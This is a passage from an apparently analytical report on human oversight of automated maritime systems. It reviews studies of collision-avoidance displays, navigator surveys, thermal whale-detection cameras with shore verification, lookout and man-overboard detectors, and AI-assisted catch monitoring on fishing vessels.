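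In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The study used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four versions of the display, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and the data it had used. According to the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, their design drew on observations of and interviews with 11 navigators and on workshops with five.

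More transparency improved situation awareness without adding to mental workload. Complex traffic worsened almost every measure, including workload and the time navigators needed to understand the display. But transparency cancelled the effect of complexity on the second level of situation awareness, comprehension, so navigators with the fuller display understood the system's reasoning as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic. Navigators took longer to work out what the system had decided and what it was going to do when the display showed its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in using such displays where time is short.

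This is better evidence than the self-ratings from the fjord, because the researchers tested what the navigators knew instead of asking them to rate their own understanding. But the navigators' task was to interpret the system, which is only a step towards overruling it at the right moment. A display could help them interpret the system correctly without making them any better at judging when to overrule it.

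Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, tested layers of labels, diagrams and simulations on nautical students and licensed navigators. The participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen, which fits the earlier request for a fast-forward function. However, situation awareness did not improve at every level, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. A display that makes the machine's plan look complete and well reasoned may encourage the person to let the system carry it out. That may be the right response when the system is good, but it defeats the purpose of having an officer there to catch bad proposals.

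### Why this turn and not another

An alternative to showing all of the reasoning is to answer the question a navigator would probably ask, which is why the system prefers this manoeuvre to the obvious other one. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a display that does this. Their collision-avoidance program gives every possible manoeuvre a cost for each of several objectives, adds the costs up and proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total:

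total cost = collision risk + breaches of the COLREGs + deviation from the planned course and speed + changes from the previous command

To explain a proposal, the program compares it with holding course and with one alternative, such as a turn to port. For each comparison it finds the objective on which the proposal has the biggest advantage and shows only that one, in terms a navigator uses. Collision risk becomes a passing distance, for example, and a breach of the COLREGs becomes a rule number. Here is an invented case, leaving out the last term:

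| Manoeuvre | Collision risk | COLREGs | Deviation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to starboard (proposed) | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Hold course | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Turn to port | 3 | 10 | 4 | 17 |

The starboard turn's biggest advantage over holding course is a lower collision risk, so the display would show that the turn leaves more distance to the other ship. Its biggest advantage over turning to port is better compliance with the COLREGs, so in that case the display would show the relevant rule.

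The explanations are short and an officer can check them, but they are one-sided because the program never mentions an objective on which the alternative was better. In the invented case, the officer doesn't learn that turning to port would stay closer to the planned route. This hardly matters when the weights are right, but an officer who is supposed to catch a badly weighted decision also needs to see the arguments against it. A boat that the sensors missed doesn't enter the program's calculation, so no explanation will mention it.

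Four experienced officers tried the display. Each watched videos of four encounters, which they could pause and rewind, and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. They accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in the same encounter, in which two ships were approaching head-on. In that encounter, three officers wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that would have departed from the COLREGs. The program could not do this, but a person can radio another ship and ask what it intends to do instead of guessing.

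The officers liked the explanations, particularly the comparison with an alternative, though Jose and colleagues warn that people tend to like new things. The officers also thought the explanations slowed reactions. One ignored them in the simplest encounter because the route on the screen was clear enough, while another thought they could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues conclude that it might be best for a system to give explanations on request.

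The study had no comparison version without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations changed anyone's decision. The program also had every ship's exact position, and the officers' own vessel was an eight-metre boat capable of 34 knots, on which they could decide far later than on a tanker. The study is useful for its design ideas and for the refusals, but it is not yet evidence that explaining a manoeuvre makes supervision safer.

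### Nineteen navigators and a manoeuvre adviser

When a system only gives advice, the navigator keeps steering and can follow or ignore the advice. In *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022), 19 Swedish navigators tried such a system, made by the equipment maker Wärtsilä. It proposes changes to course or speed and can "play ahead", showing on the chart how the situation would develop if the navigator followed its suggestion. Its calculations assume that all other ships keep their course and speed.

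Groups of three navigators sailed in the same traffic, each on their own simulator bridge, so the other ships were steered by people who could react. Each navigator completed three scenarios of about 25 minutes, some with the adviser and some without. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each group together.

Most of the navigators liked the adviser. One called it a "buddy" and another compared it to a co-pilot, because it confirmed what they were already planning. They valued the play-ahead function most, since ordinary bridge equipment doesn't show how a manoeuvre would unfold or when the ship could return to its route. They also thought the adviser was blunt, because it considered only its own ship and didn't account for how a turn would affect encounters between other ships. The navigators regarded considering those effects as a large part of good seamanship. Several called the adviser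 a "black box" and said they would hesitate to trust it without knowing how it produced its suggestions.

Navigators tended to dismiss the adviser, sometimes as dangerous, if it disagreed with them early in a scenario, but were more tolerant of odd suggestions later if it had agreed with them early on. Neither reaction has much to do with whether the later suggestions are right. If an adviser performs well in the first easy encounters of a voyage, navigators may be too tolerant of its suggestions in the first hard one. This is a plausible route to automation bias, even in people who don't particularly want to be led by a machine.

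The study's scenarios were also simple, with three ships, good visibility, no wind and no current. The COLREGs usually gave a clear answer, so the adviser and the navigator mostly agreed on it. Aylward and colleagues say that heavier traffic would call for more judgment. All 19 participants were men trained in Sweden, seven were students, and 15 had said beforehand that they were positive or very positive about this kind of support. People who talk in a group also influence one another. The interviews are good evidence of what navigators want from an adviser, but not that anyone steered more safely with it.

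### An assistant that was never wrong

A survey from Antwerp reached more people but was less realistic. For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and alumni of the Antwerp Maritime Academy between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half of the 66 were captains or officers of the watch, and half of those who reported their experience had spent more than six years at sea.

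Respondents imagined being a master who arrives late on the bridge, after the officer on watch has delayed calling for help. They looked at chart and radar-style images of a developing encounter and wrote what they would do. Then they saw the same images with the output of an AI "maritime assistant", which gave its decision and showed how much the rudder and speed had influenced it. The first encounter was clear, and the second was ambiguous, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy nearby.

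Trust in the assistant was moderate and hardly changed between the two encounters. Respondents generally disagreed with statements that it was deceptive or unreliable, but were typically neutral on statements that it deserved confidence. Older and more experienced respondents did not trust it significantly less. The typical respondent disagreed with the statement "After seeing the assistant, I changed what I intended to do."

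That answer can't show whether officers hold on to their own judgment. The researchers had matched the assistant's advice to the correct decision in every image, and most respondents had already chosen that action before they saw the advice, so they had no reason to change their minds. The survey had almost no cases where the respondent was wrong and the assistant was right, and none where the assistant was wrong and the respondent was right. A study needs both kinds to find out whether an assistant corrects people or misleads them.

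The trust scores stayed steady for the same reason. Trust isn't tested when a machine makes no mistakes, and users looking at a still image can't find out later whether the advice was good. Jirak and colleagues acknowledge that the images may not have been realistic or engaging enough. The 100 people who left the survey unfinished may also have thought less of the assistant, or of the survey, than those who finished.

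Navigators' words and actions differed in other cases too. The trainees in the fjord were lukewarm about relying on the system for critical decisions, yet they left it in control in half of the runs, including some where they should have taken over. The officers who caused the close-quarters situations would presumably have confidently described themselves as vigilant in any survey. Opinions are good evidence of what crews will accept, what confuses them and which functions they want, but the small simulator experiments are better evidence than the large surveys of how well crews supervise a machine.

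### The fear of losing the skill

In all of the surveys and interviews, some navigators worried that officers would rely too much on these tools. One respondent in Antwerp feared that with an assistant "the OOW [officer of the watch] would stop thinking by himself", and another wrote that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic on their own. The Swedish navigators worried that colleagues would take shortcuts, and said the tools should not be a reason to teach less of the COLREGs and basic navigation. Some pointed out that this reliance had begun long before AI, with radar and electronic charts.

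Norwegian officers have the same concern. *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) describes a study in which Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology sorted written comments from 1,009 captains and mates into 12 themes. These included sensor reliability, the need for manual override, what happens in a blackout, and who would evacuate the passengers. Aalberg was surprised that many respondents worried most about their own skills and about growing lazy if they only sat and watched. One wrote that crews already expect an alarm "on absolutely everything".

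The study has enough comments to be a good guide to the range of seafarers' concerns, but it can't show that crews have become lazier. People who write comments on a survey may be those with the most objections to automation. Seafarers also have jobs to protect, and several comments were about keeping enough crew on board. They could still be right, since a captain who has manoeuvred a ferry in a gale knows better than most developers what the work involves. Aalberg gives the example of quickly evacuating a full ferry, a task that lookout cameras won't take over.

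Skill loss can mean two things: an experienced officer may get out of practice, or a junior officer may never acquire the skill. The first is easier to deal with, because the officer has already learned the skill and can practise it with the system switched off. The second could take years to show, and by then the officers who learned without the system will have retired.

Some Antwerp respondents expected the opposite for juniors. They thought an assistant would give young officers confidence and help them learn, by confirming good decisions or showing the possible consequences of poor ones. Both outcomes are possible with the same software. Officers get feedback on every encounter if they decide before looking at the suggestion, but if they wait for it, they only practise accepting it.

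None of these studies followed officers long enough to see which happens. The simulator sessions lasted from half an hour to about four hours, and the participants were new to the systems they used. A proper test would give some trainees an assistant for a year and others none, then test them all on a simulator bridge without it. Until someone runs that test, the worry about skills is a reasonable forecast by people who know the job, about as well supported as the developers' forecast that rested officers will perform better.

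This debate is hard to apply to small fishing boats. Participants in the studies came from maritime academies and the bridges of larger ships, and no study covered fishing skippers as a group. The Swedish navigators thought that only proficient officers should use the adviser and that it should never make up for poor training. A small-boat watchkeeper with little formal training may have less skill to lose and more to gain from a warning. But by the navigators' standard, that watchkeeper is also the least able to tell when the warning, or the turn that comes with it, is wrong.

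## Lookout cameras, man-overboard detectors and whale alerts in service

Nobody can replay the same traffic on a working ship with and without the system, so evidence from service consists mostly of counts, such as alerts sent or close encounters logged, often collected by the company that sells the system. Whale detection is the best documented case. It is also the clearest example of a verifier, because a specialist ashore checks each detection before the crew hear about it.

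### From a warm breath to an alert on the bridge

The best-known whale-alert system comes from WhaleSpotter, a company founded in 2024 to sell technology from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) in Massachusetts. The system uses a thermal camera to look for a whale's blow, the breath it exhales at the surface. The blow and the body are about two degrees Celsius warmer than the water, according to Science News' *AI-powered whale-spotting tech may help save San Francisco Bay's gray whales*.

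A computer near the camera classifies each warm patch with a program trained on hundreds of thousands of thermal images, including birds, breaking waves and boats so that it would learn to reject them. If it classifies a patch as a whale, it sends a short video clip ashore with the position, bearing and time. A specialist accepts or rejects the clip within about 30 seconds, and confirmed whales appear on a display on the ship's bridge. *How AI is Saving Whales*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, says that as little as a minute passes between classification and alert. WHOI says the human check takes 15 seconds. Neither reports how long the slowest checks take, which is when a ship is most likely to reach a whale before the warning arrives.

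Having a specialist ashore verify alerts works well for whales partly because a blow lasts only a few seconds, and the whale may then dive. An officer who hears an unverified alert and looks out of the window may see an empty sea whether the alert was true or false. The specialist can replay the clip, and so has better evidence than the officer. A boat usually stays in view, so the officer can check it directly.

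The developers keep the human check mainly because captains would learn to ignore a system that gave false alarms. Daniel Zitterbart, WhaleSpotter's chief scientist, wants captains to receive no false alerts. In ROFFS's *Ping, You’ve Got Whale*, he recalls people asking whether human validation was overkill and whether the company could drop it. Shawn Henry, the company's chief executive, hopes to drop it eventually. He told Katherine Bourzac, in an IEEE Spectrum article republished as AI Nexus Daily's *Thermal Cameras and AI Help Ships Steer Clear of Gray Whales* (2026), that the company trains the program on the specialists' verdicts. The program can already recognise a second breath from the same whale, so it doesn't send every blow for checking.

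### Thousands of detections from a few whales

On 19 May 2026, scientists, the US Coast Guard and ferry operators launched a WhaleSpotter camera network in San Francisco Bay. Hungry gray whales have been stopping there on their migration, in the path of ferries, tankers and container ships. The first camera is on Angel Island, and the second is on a ferry that crosses the bay.

The warning involves more people here than on a single ship. Inside Climate News reports that after a specialist confirms a whale, scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, add it to an online map that mariners and the Coast Guard's traffic service can see. Traffic officers can then radio nearby vessels. The ferry also gets an audio alert and a mark on a monitor, although the monitor didn't connect properly at first and captains had to rely on spoken alerts. Ferry captains already had a rule to stay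 half a nautical mile away from whales or, if that isn't possible, slow to 10 knots.

The system logged 6,600 detections in its first week and a half and more than 16,900 by early July. The Batch wrongly reported the first figure as 6,600 whales. The scientists told Bourzac that the detections might come from just a few whales lingering in front of the camera. This is consistent with the detection rate, which averaged about one every 2.3 minutes over ten and a half days. A single whale that stayed in view and breathed at that rate would produce all 6,600.

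WhaleSpotter's worldwide totals have the same limitation. The company lists 78 detections in 2019, 51,258 in 2024 and 129,974 in 2025. Most of the growth could come from installing more cameras and pointing them at places with more whales. The company also reports 230,000 whales detected over more than 47 years of combined operation, or at most 13 a day per installation. The San Francisco system detected about 630 a day in its first days. The counts show that the equipment works outside the laboratory and that the specialists have plenty of work, but they don't measure how many whales the cameras missed or how many ships changed course.

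Nautilus reported that only a few ships, all of modest size, had opted to receive round-the-clock alerts in 2024, when the network made its 51,000 detections. A detection therefore does not mean that a crew received a warning.

The checking looks manageable. If a specialist spent 30 seconds on each detection from 2025, the whole network would need about three hours of work a day. Rejected clips take time too, and if only one clip in six showed a whale, roughly the proportion in the Canadian trial described below, the total would be about 18 hours a day. Several people working in shifts could do that, provided the clips didn't all arrive at once.

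### Seabirds off Atlantic Canada

The most informative test of thermal whale detection without a verifier took place in summer 2017, on a 38-metre research vessel off Nova Scotia and Newfoundland. Smith, Zitterbart and colleagues compared a rotating thermal camera with human observers and underwater microphones in *A field comparison of marine mammal detections* (2020). The vessel travelled at about five knots. Some observers wore a headset that beeped whenever the camera's program detected something. They could then watch a six-second clip on a tablet or ignore the beep.

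The program made 9,189 detections, of which 1,427 (15.5%) were whales, dolphins or other marine mammals. Birds caused about half of the false alarms and waves about a quarter. Shearwaters caused the most false alarms among the birds, by floating in groups on calm water, moving along the surface before take-off, and gliding behind a wave and reappearing. The voyage lasted less than 25 days, so false alarms averaged at least a dozen an hour, and at times several alerts arrived within a minute. When the alerts became overwhelming, the observers switched them off.

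These were experienced biologists whose only job was to look for marine mammals. An officer who also has to steer and answer the radio would probably lose patience sooner. On seven earlier expeditions in the Arctic and Southern Oceans, a related system averaged only about six false alarms an hour, though flocks of birds sometimes pushed the rate above one a minute. Baille and Zitterbart (2021) speculate in *Effectiveness of surface-based North Atlantic right whale detection methods* that a crew would soon ignore warnings even at six false ones an hour. That rate amounts to 24 in a four-hour watch, more than the invented skipper with the lenient setting heard in a week.

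The headset alerts didn't visibly help observers find more animals. Of the 146 separate sightings by assisted observers, 15 came after an alert, 16 came before the alert arrived, and 115 had no alert. During the 80 hours when an assisted observer, an unassisted one and a microphone operator were all on duty, the assisted observer recorded 40 encounters with marine mammals and the unassisted one recorded 47. That gap is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that the alerts did harm.

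The camera detected only 28% of the encounters that the observers recorded, and 21% of those with large whales. The observers recorded only 21% of the encounters that the camera detected. Both clearly missed most of what was there, often in different places. A verifier could have removed the shearwaters from this system's output, but could not have recovered the whales that the camera missed.

This was a hard test for the camera. It stood 7.8 metres above the waterline, compared with more than 15 metres in earlier installations, and the small vessel often rolled beyond the limits of the device that kept it level. When the picture was unsteady, the program missed more animals and raised more false alarms. The equipment didn't record when this happened, so the researchers couldn't exclude those periods. Better conditions can give much better results. In *Scaling the laws of thermal imaging-based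 whale detection*, Zitterbart, Smith and colleagues (2020) used data from several oceans and found that thermal imaging detected more whales than human observers did.

Bad weather remains a problem for any such camera. The Canadian camera made 4.1 detections an hour in dry, clear air, 0.4 in fog and none in rain or drizzle, although Bourzac writes that thermal cameras can keep watch on foggy afternoons. The observers' rate fell less, from 2.4 to 1.0. Only the microphones maintained their detection rate, but they depend on the animals making a sound.

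### What "99 percent" might mean

WhaleSpotter advertises whale alerts with "99% efficacy", while The Batch credits the system with 99 percent accuracy. In a presentation, the company promises "near ZERO false alerts" and says the system reduces the risk of strikes by 90 to 99%. The Maritime Executive's *Matson Partners with WhaleSpotter* quotes the head of the shipping line Matson as saying the technology now meets its "zero-false-alert requirements". Matson is a customer and gave WHOI a $1 million grant to develop the system. None of these statements comes with a published test, a definition of the percentage or a rate of missed whales.

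The Canadian data show how much the definition matters. In a first human check, 1,501 of the voyage's detections were accepted as marine mammals. Three other observers then reviewed those clips and rejected 74. The first check had removed 99% of the program's false alarms, so a company could truthfully call such a check 99% effective, even though 5% of the detections it accepted were false.

This is the closest thing to a measurement of a whale verifier's error rate. It doesn't cover WhaleSpotter, whose specialists may be better practised and have newer cameras. The second review covered only the clips that the first had accepted, so it would have missed any real whales that the first had rejected.

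The claim about strikes may come from the developers' computer simulation, which Baille and Zitterbart published as a preprint in 2021. They moved virtual ships and right whales around a grid for an hour, using dive patterns from tagged whales, and measured the share of whales detected early enough for the ship to react. The share was above 90% for a ship travelling at 5 metres per second (just under 10 knots) with a reliable detection range of at least a kilometre.

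That figure is similar to the company's 90%, but it measures only the share of whales detected in time. It would equal the reduction in strikes only if every captain responded and every response worked. If a system detects 90% of whales in time and captains act successfully on 70% of the warnings, strikes fall by 63%. The model also assumes that the camera detects every blow within its reliable range, whereas the real camera off Canada missed most of the large whales that people saw.

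Poor reporting is common across the field. Szesciorka, Severy and colleagues (2026), in *A call to standardize metrics for monitoring baleen whales*, reviewed 38 studies and reports on technologies for finding whales, mainly with offshore construction in mind. Only 10% calculated precision (another name for positive predictive value) or recall (the hit rate). One estimated the probability that a whale would enter a protected zone undetected. Three discussed the delay between a detection and its delivery, all for underwater microphones, so the only delay figures for thermal cameras are those quoted by developers and journalists.

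### How much time a check uses up

A ship at 20 knots covers about 620 metres in a minute. If its camera detects a whale seven kilometres ahead, the ship will reach the whale in just over 11 minutes, so a one-minute check of the detection leaves more than ten minutes. The table shows the same calculation for shorter distances and for a ship at 10 knots.

| Distance at detection | Time to reach it at 20 knots | Left after a one-minute check | Time to reach it at 10 knots | Left after a one-minute check |
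|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 km | 11.3 min | 10.3 min | 22.7 min | 21.7 min |
| 3.7 km (2 nautical miles) | 6.0 min | 5.0 min | 12.0 min | 11.0 min |
| 1 km | 1.6 min | 0.6 min | 3.2 min | 2.2 min |
| 500 m | 49 seconds | none | 1.6 min | 0.6 min |

The camera on Angel Island has a range of seven kilometres, but it stands on a Coast Guard tower, so that figure is optimistic for a ship. Inside Climate News reports that the system is reliable to two nautical miles. *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL) for North Atlantic Right Whale Detection* (Kirsch, Weber and Adams, 2025), a review for the US fisheries agency NOAA, puts the limit at three to six kilometres in ideal conditions and one kilometre or less in difficult ones.

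With a camera on shore, the warning time depends on the distance between the whale and the ship, which may be 300 metres even if both are five kilometres from the camera. The island camera therefore helps most when a ship is still on its way and the traffic service can tell the crew that whales have been feeding near their route.

The ship must also begin to turn or slow down well before it reaches the whale. Suppose it needs one nautical mile, as with the unlit fishing boat earlier. At 20 knots, a detection at seven kilometres then leaves about seven minutes to decide after the check, and a detection at two nautical miles leaves about two. At one kilometre the ship is already too close, so skipping the check wouldn't help.

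Verification ashore therefore suits slow ships best. Baille and Zitterbart call this a key finding of their simulation, because at 10 knots a delay of a few minutes makes little difference to the share of whales detected in time. But for ships that needed ten minutes to react, doubling the speed to nearly 20 knots cut that share by 47 to 81%, depending on the camera's range. Fast vessels that turn easily can still avoid a whale at short range, but only if the alert arrives within seconds. In 2021 Baille and Zitterbart thought this would require an observer on board, which they considered too expensive for widespread use. For supertankers and large container ships at full speed, no camera then available had enough range. *Effectiveness of surface-based detection methods for vessel strike mitigation* (Baille and Zitterbart, 2022), the peer-reviewed version, keeps that conclusion for ultra-large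 container ships.

By May 2026 Matson had the cameras on eight container ships. The simulation doesn't rule out a benefit on these ships, since the result depends on how fast each ship travels and how quickly it can turn. For the same reason, success on a slow ferry is weak evidence that the cameras would help a container ship in mid-ocean.

A small boat would leave less time for verification than a whale does. A low fibreglass hull might not stand out until it is 500 metres away, a distance a ship at 20 knots covers in 49 seconds. If a clip were sent ashore for checking, the ship would pass the spot before the approval arrived. Even a 15-second check would take almost a third of the available time, and a one-minute loss of the data link would take all of it. A boat at eight knots would also travel 250 metres during a one-minute check, so its verified position would already be out of date.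 A right whale, which swims at about 0.36 metres per second on average, travels some 20 metres in that time.

The alert should therefore go straight to the bridge, and the officer has to verify it. No specialist filters out false alarms first, so the camera or the program must be good enough to keep them rare.

### Whether ships then avoid the whales

Erin Meyer-Gutbrod, a whale researcher at the University of South Carolina who did not help develop WhaleSpotter, told Inside Climate News that "detecting a whale does not reduce its risk of a vessel strike." To reduce that risk, the captain has to be watching for the information and respond quickly.

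In their review, Kirsch and colleagues at the non-profit MITRE Corporation found no documented study in which a vessel detected a whale with any onboard sensor and used the detection to avoid it. Most tests of thermal cameras on vessels took place while the vessel was stationary or moving slowly. On a scale from 1 for basic research to 9 for routine use, they rate thermal imaging 7 for detecting right whales but 6, a demonstrated prototype, for helping an individual ship avoid them. WhaleSpotter's presentation includes an example of a ship avoiding whales, but one example can't show how often alerts lead to a successful manoeuvre, or what the ship would have done without the alert.

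The closest evidence to a comparison of outcomes is for human observers, not cameras. Baille and Zitterbart cite a 2010 study of two similar high-speed ferries on the same route. During the study, the ferry with a dedicated whale observer hit nothing, and the one without hit a fin whale. The study did have a comparison vessel, but one collision is far too little evidence to show that the observer made a difference.

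Counting dead whales in San Francisco Bay won't settle the question soon either. In 2025, 21 gray whales died in and around the bay, and ships killed about eight of them. If ships killed four in the year after the cameras arrived, the drop could easily be due to chance. The number of whales entering the bay, their health and the ship traffic also change from year to year. A better measure, available within months, would be how often ships slowed down or turned after an alert, compared with how often they did so near whales while the alerts were switched off. AIS tracks would show the manoeuvres. Withholding warnings about endangered animals raises an ethical objection, but researchers could use periods when the system was down anyway.

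On the US east coast, vessels of 65 feet or longer must slow to 10 knots in certain areas and seasons to protect right whales. In March 2026 the US government announced that it was considering changes to this rule, and NOAA said it aimed to replace the limits with alternative management areas and strike-avoidance technology. But human checks of AI detections depend on the time that slow speeds provide. If a ship travels at 20 knots instead of 10 because it has a camera, its crew have half as long to respond, and a collision is more likely to kill the whale. On the developers' own figures, cameras work best alongside a speed limit.

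### Lookout cameras and the boats they count

Companies such as Orca AI and SEA.AI also sell cameras designed to detect boats and other obstacles. Seaspan paid to equip 100 ships with Orca AI's system, so it presumably finds the product useful, though possibly for training or insurance as much as for avoiding collisions.

Collisions are too rare to test on one fleet whether such a system reduces them. If a ship has a serious collision once in 100 years of service and a lookout camera halves that risk, a study would need about 4,500 years of service with the camera and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement statistically. With 100 ships in each group, the study would take 45 years.

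Fleets and vendors can instead count close encounters, in which another vessel passes within a chosen distance. These happen often enough to show a change within months, but a fall may have causes other than better detection. Captains may keep a wider distance because they know someone ashore will review the recording. The ships may also have moved to quieter routes or sailed in a quieter season. If a company installs the cameras first on the ships with the worst records, those ships will probably improve somewhat anyway, because part of a bad record is usually bad luck.

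When the same camera system both warns the crew and logs encounters, the log leaves out the failures most worth knowing about, the encounters the system missed. If a wooden boat passes 100 metres away and neither the system nor the crew notices, the people in the boat have had a near miss, but the fleet's figures don't include it. A fleet with a worse detector could therefore appear to have a better safety record, because it would log fewer encounters.

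A company with a large fleet could run a fair comparison without much difficulty. It could install the cameras on 100 ships, record for three months with the alerts switched off, and then turn the alerts on for 50 of the ships, chosen at random. An outside analyst could sample the raw video and radar for vessels the system missed, and count close encounters as well as false alarms per watch. If a third group got the shore reviews without the alerts, the company would also learn whether any improvement came from the alerts or the reviews.

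The number of alarms per watch deserves as much attention as the encounters. A camera that gives two false alarms an hour adds eight interruptions to a four-hour watch, on top of alarms from the radar, the chart display, the autopilot and the engine. The officer has to work out which device is sounding before deciding whether the alarm matters. If each false alarm takes 30 seconds to check, the eight take only four minutes of the watch. They become a larger problem when they come close together, as the birds did off Canada. False alarms from buoys and wakes are likely to cluster near harbours, where the officer is busiest.

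### Overboard and on deck

The first minute matters more when a person falls from a ship than in any whale encounter. A ship at 20 knots leaves the person 620 metres behind in that time, and a head in the water is hard to see from a few hundred metres even by day. If nobody notices the fall, the crew may not know where to search.

Man-overboard detectors use cameras or other sensors along the ship's side to detect the fall itself. ISO 21195 is the international standard for such systems on ships. Tests have to measure the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately. Testers usually measure the hit rate by dropping dummies from the deck, and they need many drops, because even if a system detects all of 60 falls, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 5%. Measuring the false-alarm rate takes weeks at sea, with gulls, spray and rubbish passing the sensors,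 because a short harbour trial includes few of the things that cause false alarms.

If a ship has one false alarm a day and one real fall in ten years, only about one alarm in 3,650 is real. A crew member on board can check most alarms in seconds by replaying the video, much as WhaleSpotter's specialists do remotely over a satellite link. But it is difficult to stay attentive after a thousand false alarms set off by gulls.

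The system should mark the position and save the video immediately, without waiting for that check. The mark preserves the most important piece of information if the alarm is true, and someone can easily delete it if not. Turning a large ship around is expensive and can be dangerous in traffic, so that decision can wait the few seconds it takes to look at the recording. Saving the position and video autonomously therefore helps people make a better decision about whether to turn.

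An alarm in the wheelhouse is useless when the only person aboard a fishing boat falls into the water. A boat still moving at five knots travels 26 metres in ten seconds, which is already too far for most people to swim in boots and oilskins, let alone against the wind. An automatic engine stop gives the skipper some chance of getting back, and an automatic distress message calls for help if that fails. A tag worn by the skipper can trigger both when the boat loses its radio signal. A short countdown before the engine stops would let a second person aboard cancel a false alarm, but for a skipper alone it mainly lets the boat get farther away.

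Stopping the engine also has risks. A boat without power can turn side-on to the waves or drift onto rocks, and in a strong wind it may drift faster than a person can swim. So the best automatic response depends on the boat and where it is. When working close to shore, some skippers may reasonably want the system to send the distress message without stopping the engine.

A winch accident leaves even less time to react. If a crew member's sleeve catches while the winch is hauling rope at one metre per second, and a colleague takes two seconds to notice and reach the control, the winch pulls in two more metres of rope. A camera that detects a hand or a body too close to the drum could stop the winch in a fraction of that time. An alarm makes little sense here, because the person who hears it is either already caught or has to run to the switch.

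False stops also cause fairly little trouble on a winch, at least when it can hold its load safely. Two false stops a day at 30 seconds each would take a minute of the crew's time. Forty would take 20 minutes, and the crew would probably disable the camera, as the observers off Canada did with their headsets. A sensible design would let the system stop the winch but not restart it. A crew member would have to look at the drum and press the button, since a restart with someone's arm still in the rope would be worse than any number of false stops. If a sudden stop could swing a heavy trawl door across the deck, the winch should slow down under control instead of locking at once.

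## Fish-counting cameras and the people who check them

Many fishing vessels carry deck cameras, most of which record the catch rather than the crew. Electronic monitoring combines these cameras with GPS and sensors on the fishing gear. The results affect catch limits, protected species and penalties for fishers, but not anyone's immediate safety. These programs are useful evidence on human oversight because a person routinely checks the machine's detections, and researchers can score both the person and the machine against a reference.

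More vessels are getting cameras. England will require them on large fishing vessels (Heath, 2026, *England to require cameras on large fishing vessels to protect marine life*). The seafood company Thai Union has chosen Zunibal to put AI-assisted video review on tuna vessels in the Indian Ocean (MarineLink, 2026, *Thai Union Taps Zunibal for AI-Powered Monitoring of Tuna Fleet*).

The main obstacle is the time it takes to watch the video. Longliners catch tuna and swordfish on a line with thousands of baited hooks. Stahl and Carnes (2020), in *Detection Accuracy in the Hawaiʻi Longline Electronic Monitoring Program*, put an average Hawaiian trip at 13 hauls, and each haul takes about 12 hours. The resulting video, about 156 hours, takes almost 20 hours to watch at eight times normal speed, not counting pauses to identify fish. In many fisheries the reviewer gets the hard drive only after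 the vessel returns to port, and may not watch the video until months later, long after the fish have been sold.

### From the deck to the reviewer's screen

The Nature Conservancy and the software company Tryolabs built a system that does the first review of camera footage on board. The Nature Conservancy's *Monitoring Fishing Activity on the Edge* (2026) describes a trial with Costa Rican partners on one tuna longliner in the eastern tropical Pacific.

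A program on a small onboard computer detects and tracks each fish in the footage and identifies its species. It then checks whether the fish crosses a virtual line along the edge of the deck. The program counts a fish as retained if it crosses from the water and stays aboard, and as discarded if it crosses back. Animals that the crew release in the water never cross the line, so at the end of the day a separate program looks for them among detections near the surface that don't match any counted fish.

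At five in the afternoon the computer compiles a report and sends it ashore by satellite. Each catch entry includes the species, the time, whether the crew kept it, the program's confidence and a short clip. The reviewer "just clicks play" to verify the species, Vienna Saccomanno of The Nature Conservancy told the Global Seafood Alliance. The reviewer can confirm or correct the entry, and the final catch record is meant to be based on the reviewer's judgment.

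The report also gives the day a risk score from 1 to 3, which helps the monitoring team decide what to check first. The score rises if the machine's count disagrees with the captain's log, if the program detects an illegal species, or if the vessel fished in a protected area. Technical faults and signs that the program missed fish also raise it, but carry less weight.

### Good at tuna, poor at discards

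Tryolabs tested its own system on six days of footage that it had not used for training. It compared the results with those of expert reviewers at the inspection company Bureau Veritas, a partner in the project, who had watched all the footage. The table converts the published error rates into detections per 100 real events.

| | Found by the program | Missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
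| Fish kept on board | 94 | 6 | 2 |
| Fish discarded from the deck | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Animals released in the water | 77 | 23 | 31 |

A perfect reviewer who saw only the clips would remove every false detection (last column) but could not add the fish that were missed (middle column), so the record would still lack 40 of every 100 deck discards. For retained fish, the reviewer would have only two false detections to remove for every 94 correct ones. The discard figures are rough because the test footage contained few discards.

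Accuracy also varied by species. The program found every retained yellowfin tuna and dolphinfish, did moderately well on sailfish and striped marlin, and did much worse on swordfish and blue marlin, which resemble other billfish. But the test footage had only ten tracked yellowfin, and a program that missed a quarter of all yellowfin would still find all ten about once in 18 tries. Early versions also mistook hoses, buoys and the crew's boots for fish, so Tryolabs added over 14,000 training images without fish.

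The system did much worse in daily use. Over five days in early 2025, Bureau Veritas counted 144 catches and the computer on the vessel counted 69. The crew shut off the computer's power in the evening to save energy, which left 21% to 45% of each day's footage unprocessed. When Tryolabs processed the complete footage ashore, the count rose to 111, closing a little over half of the gap. The remaining shortfall is larger than a 6% miss rate would produce, perhaps because these totals include discards.

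This undermines the comparison with the captain's log. On one of the five days, the captain logged 29 fish, Bureau Veritas counted 45, and the onboard computer counted 18. Anyone who compared the log only with the computer's count would have concluded that the captain had reported too many fish. The computer's count exceeded the captain's on only one of the five days.

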